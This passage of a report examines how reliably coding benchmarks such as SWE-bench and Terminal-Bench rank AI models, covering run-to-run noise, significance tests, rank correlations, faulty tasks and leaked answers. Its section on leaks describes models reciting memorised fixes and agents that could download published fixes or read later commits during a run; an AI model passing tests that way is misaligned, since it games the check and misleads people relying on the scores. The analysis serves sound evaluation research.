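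By this rule, only a few of the differences in the February 2026 "Bash Only" ranking mean more than chance. Claude Opus 4.5, at 76.8%, needed a lead of about 3.7 points. It led GPT-5.2 by 4 points, but Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 by only 1. The reversal between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 that CAIS found on SWE-bench Pro is less likely to be chance, because the gap between the two models shifted by 10.5 points from the vendors' figures to the Terminus 2 results. Even if all four scores came from separate sets of 731 tasks, chance would rarely produce a shift of more than about 7 points.

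These formulas assume that tasks succeed or fail independently, which is optimistic. SWE-bench draws all its tasks from 12 projects, and a model that knows one project well may do well on all of that project's tasks. Miller recommends correcting for such clusters, and found that the correction tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than the simple formula predicts, especially for agents. A slow server, for instance, could affect many tasks at once. The thresholds above are therefore better read as minimums.

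### How much one configuration varies

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) in two harnesses, R2E-Gym and their own minimal nano-agent. They ran each model-harness pair at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories, or records of complete attempts.

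The best and worst runs of a configuration were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. A tester who ran Qwen3-32B once in R2E-Gym could have reported anything from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Results still varied with the temperature set to 0, which should make a model choose the most likely token every time. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change a token, and every later token depends on it. In one task from Django, a web framework, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Testers who use temperature 0 to get steadier results may also get a lower score. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview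 dropped from 31.4% to 20.4% at that setting.

Using the median standard deviation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power takes about 9 runs of each agent. A 1-point difference takes 36 runs, and a 5-point difference takes 2. These figures are for repeated runs on the same 500 tasks, so they don't include the variation that comes from which tasks were chosen.

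A total score can stay steady while the results on many individual tasks change, because gains and losses cancel. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of one configuration with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. The scores ranged from 17.3% to 18.7%, but the chance of solving a task rose from 17.9% with one attempt to 23.9% with two. That rise implies that two runs differ in outcome on about 12% of the tasks, which is the flip rate. If tasks vary independently, the flip rate can also be estimated as 2n × SD², where n is the number of tasks and SD is the standard deviation of the total score between runs. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, that is 2 × 500 × 0.011² ≈ 0.12, or about 60 of the 500 tasks.

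The three models in this experiment solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks. Current leaders may vary less from run to run on easy benchmarks, since a task that a model passes every time adds no variation. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the best scores are around 65%, so they can still vary a lot between runs.

### The top of the SWE-bench leaderboard

SWE-bench's maintainers publish a pass or fail for each task in most leaderboard entries, so outsiders can compare entries using McNemar's test. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for 254 public entries from 2023 to 2025, using results they downloaded in July 2026. On each of four task sets, they tested whether neighbours in the ranking, up to the top thirty, differed by more than chance.

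| Task set | Tasks | Entries | Neighbouring pairs tested | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 134 | 29 | 0 |
| Lite | 299 | 84 | 29 | 0 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Test | 2,294 | 24 | 23 | 14 |

On Verified, the test found no significant difference between the systems in any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. Even in the most distinct pair, two equally good systems would show a gap at least as large more than half the time. Comparing each entry with those two to five places below it also showed no significant differences. Typical neighbours were one task apart in total score and disagreed on 61 tasks. With that many disagreements, a lead must be at least 17 tasks, or 3.4 points, to be significant under the exact test.

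The leading systems mostly solve the same tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks, and none of them solved another 51, so only the remaining 164 can affect their order. The top two each solved 396 tasks, including 18 that the other missed. When two of the 16 strongest systems had different scores, the higher-scoring one had typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the other solved. If each system's successes had been spread randomly across the tasks, that overlap would have been about 77%.

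Two runs of Devstral-2 also disagree on about 60 tasks, by the estimate above. Neighbouring entries from different teams therefore differ about as much as two runs of one somewhat weaker agent. Each entry has only one run, so Liu and colleagues can't tell how many of the 61 disagreements would remain after a rerun.

The results on the Test set suggest that the method works. Scores there ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, neighbouring systems were typically 42 tasks apart, and 14 of 23 pairs differed significantly. On Verified, the method also finds differences between systems that are further apart. Of the 435 possible pairs in the top thirty, 194 differ significantly, or 41 after a strict correction for running so many tests.

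### What a failed test leaves open

A failure to separate two systems doesn't show that they are equally good. For a typical pair on Verified, with a gap of one task and 61 disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −2.9 to +3.3 points, so either system could be ahead by an amount that some buyers would care about. To show that two systems are equivalent, a tester would first have to choose the largest gap that doesn't matter, say 1 point, and then collect enough data for the whole interval to fit between −1 and +1. Liu and colleagues set no such limit and don't claim equivalence.

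The test may also fail to separate first place from eighth, and eighth from ninth, yet separate first from ninth, which makes it awkward to divide a ranking into groups. Liu and colleagues start with the top system, add entries until one differs significantly from it, and begin a new tier there. The top thirty on Verified fall into tiers of 8, 12 and 10, but correcting for multiple tests leaves only two tiers, of 19 and 11. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the tiers as a convention and recommend publishing the grouping rule with them.

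Besides tiers, they propose reporting how many tasks still distinguish the systems in a comparison. On Verified, 94% of tasks distinguish among all 134 entries, but only 33% distinguish among the top ten. Liu and colleagues dropped the tasks that everyone solves and rescored the top thirty on 209 informative tasks. The spread from first to last grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but there were still no separable neighbours, because McNemar's test had already ignored the other tasks.

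Adding more tasks of the same kind would help very slowly. For the typical pair among the leaders, leaving out ties, reaching a significant difference would take about 26,000 tasks. If the disagreements split 60 to 40, about 900 would be enough. So Liu and colleagues recommend choosing new tasks that can produce lopsided disagreements. This is sensible, but they don't address the risk that a maintainer who picks tasks because one current system beats another on them would create the ranking while trying to measure it. Choosing the tasks with one group of models and testing another would reduce that risk.

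They also want each entry to record its model, harness and versions in a standard form, since only 46% of the entries on Verified name a single usable model. Where they could identify both the model and the harness, the harness mattered a great deal. Entries with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks, depending on which of nine harnesses they used. Their tests therefore compare finished systems and can't show whether the underlying models are equally close.

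### More tasks or more reruns?

Testers with money for more attempts can add tasks or repeat the ones they have. Miller splits the variance of a score to show what each option does. If each of n tasks gets K attempts,

SE² = (V_task + V_run/K)/n,

where V_task measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for the model, and V_run how much its results vary on a given task. More tasks shrink both parts, while more attempts shrink only the second. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, so that V_task is 1/12 and V_run is 1/6. Doubling the tasks halves the variance, but doubling the attempts cuts it by only a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

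Rerunning a benchmark helps more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already cancelled out the difficulty the models share. Wang found that most of the remaining noise usually came from variation between runs. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the run-to-run error. In that case, averaging 36 runs would let a tester detect gaps about a quarter as large as a single run could. The benefit is smaller on HumanEval, where pairing alone lowers the detectable gap between typical models from 11 points to 8, and averaging runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

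Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, with five attempts at each, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra on it by 6.6 points. If Miller's values hold for both models, and the tasks' difficulty for one has a correlation of 0.5 with their difficulty for the other, the threshold for run-to-run noise alone is about 6.2 points. Opus 5.5 would therefore probably keep its lead if both models repeated the same tasks. Also allowing for the choice of tasks would raise the threshold to about 9.3 points, which is more than the lead. The true thresholds depend on task-by-task results, but with so few tasks, the one that allows for task choice is bound to be higher.

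The leaderboard's stated margin of 2.8 points for Astra is too small to be a 95% margin that accounts for the choice of tasks, since even 330 separate tasks would give a margin of 5.3 points. Wang similarly criticizes the original Terminal-Bench paper, whose confidence intervals account only for variation between runs.

### Ranking models instead of configurations

The calculations so far compare configurations, but a claim about the models themselves needs more evidence. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used generalizability theory, which splits the variation in test results by source, to estimate how much more is needed. They analysed 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks, counting each level of reasoning effort as a separate model. The tasks include repository repair and contest programming, but also web browsing and airline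 customer service.

They estimated a standard deviation for each source on the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Squaring those estimates gives each source's approximate share of the total variance.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the benchmark | 6.00 | 31% |
| Difficulty of the task within it | 5.81 | 30% |
| Reruns and anything unexplained | 3.29 | 17% |
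| Harness suits the task | 1.06 | 5% |
| Model suits the task | 0.77 | 4% |
| Harness is better overall | 0.62 | 3% |
| Model is better overall | 0.61 | 3% |
| Harness suits the benchmark | 0.48 | 2% |
| Model and harness suit the benchmark together | 0.30 | 2% |
| Model suits the benchmark | 0.27 | 1% |
| Model suits the harness | 0.13 | 1% |

Only about 3% of the variation comes from some models being better overall, but the choice of model can still matter. The two largest sources of variation affect all models equally when they take the same tasks, so they can't change the ranking. Only the sources that favour particular models and the unexplained variation can change it.

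Hardy and colleagues combine these into a reliability, which is the share of the variance between models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. It is 1 when the test conditions have no influence on the order. With b benchmarks, t tasks in each and h harnesses, the variances in the table give

reliability = 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27/b + 0.13/h + 0.30/(bh) + 0.77/(bt) + 3.29/(bth)).

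| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One benchmark, 100 tasks, one harness | 0.45 |
| The same, with unlimited tasks | 0.46 |
| One benchmark, 100 tasks, two harnesses | 0.54 |
| Nine benchmarks, 100 tasks in all, one harness | 0.72 |

Extra tasks barely help after the first hundred, because they shrink only the last two terms. Reruns help even less, since they can reduce only part of the 3.29. Adding a second harness helps more than any number of extra tasks, and spreading the same 100 tasks over nine benchmarks helps most. Using more benchmarks matters for claims about agents in general, but someone interested only in repository repair has less reason to add airline-booking tasks.

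Hardy and colleagues analysed each benchmark separately and found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking configurations but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models. An unlimited number of tasks would have raised the reliabilities for models by at most 0.10. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses and most harnesses appeared on just one benchmark.

A difference in the range of systems probably explains why reliability is high for configurations even though Liu and colleagues could not separate 29 pairs. Reliability is high when a pool contains both weak and strong systems, since almost any test can tell those apart. Liu and colleagues calculated a similar measure of consistency for Verified and got 0.99 for all 134 entries, 0.72 for the top twenty and 0.48 for the top ten.

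## Does a lead on one kind of programming task carry over to another?

A lead on one kind of programming task usually carries over to another when the comparison covers a wide range of models. Epoch AI compared model rankings across a set of benchmarks (it gives the number as both 17 and 15), with at least five models in common between every pair. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73 overall, 0.79 within a category such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 across categories. So a model that does well in mathematics tends to do well in coding too.

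### Why a wide pool of models overstates agreement

A correlation of this size doesn't show that current rivals keep their order. Take ten models, five old and five new, and suppose that every new model beats every old one on two benchmarks. Within each group of five, suppose the order on one benchmark has nothing to do with the order on the other. For five models in random order, Σd² averages 20, so the two groups together contribute 40, and

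ρ = 1 − 6 × 40 / (10 × 99) = 0.76.

The two rankings have nothing in common except that new models beat old ones, yet ρ is slightly above Epoch's median.

Epoch AI warns about this effect because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Its results for METR's Time Horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Its results for Fiction.liveBench include only models released since December 2024, so their order has more room to differ from the order on other benchmarks.

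Vals AI ran many of the same models on the contest problems of Jain and colleagues, repository repair from SWE-bench Verified, and command-line work from Terminal-Bench 2.1, so its results can be used to measure the effect for coding alone. The first column below includes all 54 models with scores from both mini-swe-agent on SWE-bench Verified and Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench, though four of them have no contest score. The second column includes only the models that solved at least 80% of SWE-bench Verified.

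| Rankings compared | ρ, all models | ρ, stronger models only |
|---|---|---|
| Repository repair and command-line work | 0.82 (54 models) | 0.27 (23 models) |
| Contest problems and repository repair | 0.48 (50 models) | 0.05 (21 models) |

Among the stronger models, the contest ranking barely predicts the repository ranking. The correlation between repository and command-line work is also weak (ρ = 0.27), though with only 23 models the true value could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6. Removing just one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, raises ρ to 0.43. It came second of the 23 in repository repair, with 96.4%, and last in command-line work, with 54.68%.

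Some of the drop from the first column to the second is noise. Stronger models have closer scores, so their order depends more on chance, and Liu and colleagues could not distinguish between any adjacent models at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. But chance can't explain DeepSeek's fall of more than 40 points.

### Five models on three kinds of task

Vals AI stopped updating its contest and repository results in September 2026, so the newest models with all three scores are slightly older than the current leaders. The table ranks five of them against each other.

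| Model | Contest problems | Repository repair | Command-line work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2nd (89.03%) | 1st (97.00%) | 2nd (84.64%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5th (82.60%) | 2nd (96.20%) | 1st (85.77%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 3rd (88.22%) | 3rd (95.60%) | 5th (78.28%) |
| Kimi K3 | 4th (87.19%) | 4th (93.40%) | 4th (80.90%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1st (89.48%) | 5th (80.00%) | 3rd (81.27%) |

Opus 5 is first or second on all three kinds of task, and Kimi K3 is always fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol is last on contest problems but first or second on the other two. Gemini 3.8 Flash is first on contest problems and last on repository repair.

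Both of those last-place rankings look real. Sol is 4.6 points behind the next model on more than 1,000 contest problems, and Gemini is 13.4 points behind on 500 repository tasks. Other parts of the rankings are much less certain. Opus 5, Sol and Grok 4.6 are within 1.4 points of each other on repository repair. In command-line work, all five models are within 7.5 points on only 89 tasks, so a different set of tasks could easily reorder them.

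Sol's contest score may understate what it can do. GPT-5 Mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, solved 86.61% of the same problems. Sol used about 3,800 tokens per problem, compared with 6,300 for GPT-5 Mini and 10,000 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it may have done too little reasoning. However, GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the same family as Sol, used even fewer tokens and solved 85.93%, so too little reasoning can't fully explain Sol's score.

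The harness also changes from column to column. Contest problems need no agent, repository tasks ran in mini-swe-agent, and command-line tasks ran in Terminus 2. A model that works poorly in one of these harnesses would appear bad at that kind of task.

Model rankings can change with task length, even within one benchmark. Vals AI divides SWE-bench Verified by how long the tasks take. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 have almost the same total, 80.0% and 79.6%. On the 194 tasks that take less than 15 minutes, Gemini leads 90% to 84%. On the 42 tasks that take one to four hours, Sonnet leads 76% to 52%. The gap on the longer tasks is only about ten tasks, and many other pairs of models could have shown a similar pattern, so luck may have exaggerated it. Still, the matching totals don't show that the two models would perform equally well for a team that mostly has long tasks.

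Gemini 4 Argon, a newer Google model, has an even more uneven record. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests whether models can rewrite working programs in another language. In October, Argon came second with 68.17%, between Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 69.83% and GPT-6 Astra at 67.74%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Argon came 43rd with 57.68%, more than 25 points behind both Sonnet 5.5 and Astra.

### The case of Kimi K2

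Some apparent differences between tasks may come from how the scores were collected. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for ten open-weight models, mostly as the models' developers reported them. The rankings on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 have a correlation of 0.83. Two models account for most of the disagreement. Kimi K2 falls from fourth on SWE-bench Verified (71.3%) to eighth on Terminal-Bench (34.8%), while Google's Gemma 4 26B rises from ninth to sixth.

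Much of Kimi K2's drop in rank from SWE-bench Verified to Terminal-Bench could come from a favourable setup in the original SWE-bench test, and not from being better at repairing repositories than at using a command line. Kimi K2 Thinking, the same version, solved only 60.2% of SWE-bench Verified when Vals AI ran it in mini-swe-agent. That score would put it seventh in the list, one place above its Terminal-Bench rank. Nemotron Ultra, just behind Kimi K2 in the list, lost only 1.7 points in the same change of tester.

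Yu and colleagues also compared these results with simpler tests of the base models, which haven't yet been trained to work as agents. The finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified had a correlation of −0.39 with base-model scores on HumanEval and 0.46 with those on LiveCodeBench. This suggests that HumanEval is of little use for predicting which model will make a good agent. It doesn't show that skill at short problems makes a model worse at long ones, because the correlations partly reflect differences in the later training.

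### Narrower programming skills

In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) looked for differences within a single kind of task, code completion. They studied more than a billion completions from real developers, then used language models to write 1,800 similar tasks, split equally among six programming languages and six categories. The model sees the code around a gap and fills the gap, and hidden checks test the result. In one task, the surrounding code describes a subscription with a cooldown period. The model must write a method that resumes the subscription only if it is paused and the period has ended.

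The correlations between categories range from 0.16 to 0.74, with a mean of 0.44. These low figures don't necessarily mean that the models often change places, because each correlation is based on 54 points, one for each of nine models in each of six languages. A language can have difficult library tasks and easy pattern tasks for every model, which lowers the correlation without changing the models' order. Kumarappan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.17 between using library functions and extending a code pattern, but ranking the nine models by their averages over all six languages gives 0.78.

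Some of the differences between models remain after this averaging. The ranking for understanding the purpose of code has a correlation of only 0.25 with the ranking for translating between code and plain English. Llama 4 Maverick is second on the former and seventh on the latter. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 have nearly equal totals, but very different strengths:

| Category | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
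|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 43.5% | 43.3% | 40.5% |
| Understanding the code's purpose | 37.6% | 55.5% | 40.1% |
| Extending a pattern | 48.8% | 60.4% | 45.4% |
| Completing complex syntax | 51.4% | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Using library functions | 37.5% | 34.5% | 33.8% |

Each category has 300 tasks, and each model attempted every task five times. Chance can explain a 3-point gap in the last row, but not the 18- and 19-point gaps in the purpose and syntax rows.

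*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), an older study, has a more extreme example, though thinking partly explains it. The study tested 26 models on seven general coding tasks, and also tested web design with models that accept images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest for how closely its web pages matched the intended design, but it scored 57.6% on questions about a program's input or output, compared with 98.1% for o4-mini.

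On those program questions, eleven models scored above 87% and the other fifteen scored below 64%. The high scorers were all reasoning models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can also reason at length, but Gao and colleagues list it among the models that answered directly, and it scored about the same as GPT-4o, which has no thinking mode. Its low rank probably reflects that setting more than a weakness at understanding programs.

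GPT-5 had the best average rank in the study but came last of all 26 models in code review. The review scores span less than five points, from 26.9% to 31.7%, and were assigned by another language model, GPT-4o. GPT-5's fall from first to last is therefore much weaker evidence than the gaps in DevBench.

Specialised subjects can change the order of current models too. On version 0.1 of a science benchmark from Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 in every field except the mathematical sciences, where Fable 5 led with 33.3% and Sol followed with 31.4%. Results can also differ between benchmarks that appear to test the same skill. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two benchmarks for making code faster and finds a correlation of only 0.45 for the eight submissions they share.

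### Other programming languages

Model rankings seem to change less when the programming language changes than when the kind of work does. For the ten models that Yu and colleagues list, SWE-bench Verified has a correlation of 0.96 with SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses the same kind of task in nine languages. The ten include both weak and strong models, so the correlation is probably lower among models of similar ability.

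A test in Ruby gives a better idea of how current models compare. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, ran 17 models three times on each of 21 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 tied for first at 92%. Kimi K3 scored 90%, GPT-5.6 Sol 84%, Grok 4.6 83% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 71%.

Of the top fifteen models, all except Fable 5.1 also have Vals AI scores for SWE-bench Verified, where every task is in Python. The Ruby and Python rankings of these fourteen models have a correlation of 0.76, with Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 last in both. All fourteen are from 2026, so the agreement can't come from including old models. For the same models, the correlation between Python repository repair and command-line work is 0.63. This is higher than the 0.27 for the larger group of stronger models, partly because the Ruby results leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.8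 Flash, whose ranks differed most between those two kinds of task. With so few models, the difference between 0.76 and 0.63 could be due to chance.

Claude Opus 4.7 is an exception on DevBench. It passed only 9.9% of its attempts in C# but averaged 46.6% across the other five languages, which is higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro's best result in any language (45.5%). Its C# result alone therefore moved it from ahead of DeepSeek to behind it.

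Kumarappan and colleagues treat this as a real gap in Claude's knowledge of C#, because its answers also bore little resemblance to the correct code. A technical fault seems at least as likely. Mistral Medium 3.5 had a similarity of exactly zero in C# but the highest of any model in Python and Java, and a capable model should match a few words of the right answer by accident. Possible causes include answers in the wrong format and the 800-token limit on each response. The failed C# answers are worth reading before choosing a model based on this result.

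### Private company code

Most coding benchmarks use open-source projects, but many programmers work on private code with its own rules and history. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* includes both kinds. In its first results, from 2025, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7%, a gap too small to count as a lead. On tasks from private commercial projects, Claude had a small lead, 17.8% to 14.9%.

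Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built entirely from private code that the company licensed from other businesses. One task is to repair a billing system that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the system set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. The agent must work out these rules from the code and the connected services, put the right tax on each invoice, and report completed sales to the tax service.

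Specific Labs ran eight configurations on ten tasks, eight times each, for a total of 640 attempts.

| Model | Harness | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 18.8% |
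| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 16.2% |

The order on Real-SWE looks very different from the one on public code. Five of these models also have Vals AI scores for SWE-bench Verified. Among those five, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first on SWE-bench Verified and last on Real-SWE, and the reverse is true of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.7.

Ten tasks are far too few to show that private code reverses the ranking. If one model always solves a task and another never does, that task alone shifts the gap between them by 10 points. Fable 5.1 leads Astra by only 5 points, a difference of four attempts out of 80.

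Under the same rough assumptions as in the Terminal-Bench 4.0 estimate (Miller's example variances and a correlation of 0.5), two models must be about 22 points apart before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. First and last place are 22.5 points apart, so by this estimate the results barely separate them and don't separate any other pair. Confirming a 5-point lead would take about 190 tasks with eight runs each.

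The harness is another possible reason for the reversal, since Vals AI ran all five models in mini-swe-agent and Specific Labs mostly used each vendor's own harness. A company with a few hundred finished tasks of its own could avoid both problems by testing the models on them in the harness its programmers already use.

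## Do faulty tasks and leaked answers change the order?

The rankings so far assume that every pass or failure reflects a model's coding ability. In 2026, auditors of three widely used coding benchmarks found faults in roughly a sixth to a third of the tasks. A model can also pass a sound task by remembering the answer or looking it up. Both problems make scores misleading, but they can change the order only if they affect some models more than others.

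### Five ways a task can go wrong

Some tests reject correct solutions. One SWE-bench Verified task is to make the diagram tool in Pylint, a code checker, use Python's type hints. The human programmer's fix added a helper function called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name. The name isn't in the task description, so a working fix fails if its helper is called something else. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case from a project called flipt, whose developers mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of" and later corrected it. The benchmark uses the tests from before the correction, so a correct implementation fails.

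Other tests accept wrong solutions. In a SWE-bench Pro task from the forum software NodeBB, the agent must let people register with an invitation token and no email address. The tests supply an email address every time, so they would also pass code that still requires one.

A task's instructions can leave out a requirement that its tests check. In one SymPy task, the description mentions only that the function nthroot_mod misses a root, but the tests also cover two other problems that the original pull request fixed. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem and then failed the tests for the other two.

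A model may have seen a task's solution in training. Given only the identifier of a Django task about usernames, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task description and the fix, including the exact line numbers of the change.

Finally, an agent may find the solution during the run. It can download the published fix from GitHub if it has internet access. The fix may also be in the project's version history, if the container still includes later commits (saved changes).

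### When a defect can change the order

Suppose that a share f of the tasks is faulty. If model m solves a share s(m) of the sound tasks and passes a share e(m) of the faulty ones, then

score(m) = (1 − f) · s(m) + f · e(m).

Faulty tasks can change the order only when e, the share of them that a model passes, differs between models. If e is the same for every model, the scores shift and the gaps between them shrink, but the order stays the same. For example, a benchmark might have 30% faulty tasks, with model A solving 60% of the sound tasks and model B solving 58%. If both fail every faulty task, A leads 42.0% to 40.6%. If A passes 5% of the faulty tasks and B passes 10%, that 5-point difference outweighs A's 2-point lead on the sound tasks, and B leads 43.6% to 43.5%.

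The same formula covers leaks, with f as the share of tasks whose answers have leaked. An audit that only counts faulty tasks measures f, so it can't show whether the order changes. That depends on how e varies between models, which is harder to find out.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 with the SWE-bench team. It audited the benchmark after the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The audit covered the 138 tasks that o3, one of OpenAI's older reasoning models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

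OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Tests were too strict in 35.5% of the audited tasks, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems. The true share of faulty tasks in the benchmark could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. The audit also started from failures, so it was unlikely to find tests that are too lenient.

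Strong models now pass many of the faulty tasks, which OpenAI describes as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code without internet access on 492 of the 500 tasks, and it solved 458. Even if all 34 failures and all 8 omitted tasks were faulty, Opus 5.5 would still have passed 40 of the 82 faulty tasks. It could have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the fixes.

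OpenAI also tested directly whether models had memorized the tasks. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, while a judge model rated how much task-specific detail they revealed. All three could recite parts of some tasks or their fixes. GPT-5.2 reproduced the code of one Django fix, and Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from a fix to the astronomy library Astropy. The test shows that all three vendors' models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI gives no totals by model, so we can't tell which gained the most.

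Whether a model passes a task can depend on what it has memorized. The tests for another Django task require a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and it included one in its solution. This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, more than the 4 points between GPT-5.2 and first place on the "Bash Only" board that month. Claude and Gemini may have gained as much in the same way. But recall doesn't always help. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money? (2026)* found that Kimi K3 tends to write out what it takes to be the original fix and later abandon it.

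Press (2026), a co-author of SWE-bench, rejects the general claim that public benchmarks are invalid because models have already trained on the answers. Press points out that scores on these benchmarks start near 0%, which wouldn't happen if models had memorised the solutions. SWE-bench fits this argument, since even the best model of 2023 solved almost none of its tasks, although every fix was already public. But the argument barely applies to later models, which developers trained after the tasks and fixes had spread as a benchmark.

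OpenAI competes on SWE-bench Verified, and it was not leading the "Bash Only" board when it dropped the benchmark. Anyone can check the examples it published, so its interest in the result is not much of a reason to doubt them. A bigger concern is that the audit covered only tasks that OpenAI's o3 had trouble with. If maintainers deleted the faulty ones, the scores would shift in favour of o3, and perhaps related models, even if every deletion were justified. Starting from a random sample, or from the failures of several vendors' models, would avoid this.

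### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after five months. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed:

- Agents based on Codex inspected each project, ran its tests and studied failed attempts. A researcher then made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
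- Five software engineers examined each task, forming their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both of their figures could be too low. The engineers called lenient tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

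*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had warned about the benchmark the day after OpenAI first recommended it. Its audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude, found that lenient tests were among the most common faults. A commenter who later audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That estimate is lower than OpenAI's partly because it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass.

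As on Verified, the best models pass some of the broken tasks. The top score on the public set had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests can explain about 30 of those. The model passed the other 26 or more despite overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading instructions.

The audit doesn't show whether other models would have done this equally often. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI published its finding but not the label for each task. Without those labels, outsiders can't rescore the models on the sound tasks and compare the two orders. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset, which would show whether the order had changed. According to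 Ganhotra, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 both mention signs of memorisation in notes to their SWE-bench Pro scores.

Scale AI's leaderboard page for SWE-bench Pro, as archived on October 22, does not mention OpenAI's audit. It describes the precautions Scale AI took when building the benchmark, which included having staff list the requirements for each task and check the tests for relevance, and choosing public projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them. The commenter who audited the whole set reported the faults to the maintainers and got no reply. GPT-5.4 ranks second on Scale AI's leaderboard with 59.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 51.9%, so OpenAI's models do not always do badly on the benchmark it rejected.

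### Repairing Terminal-Bench

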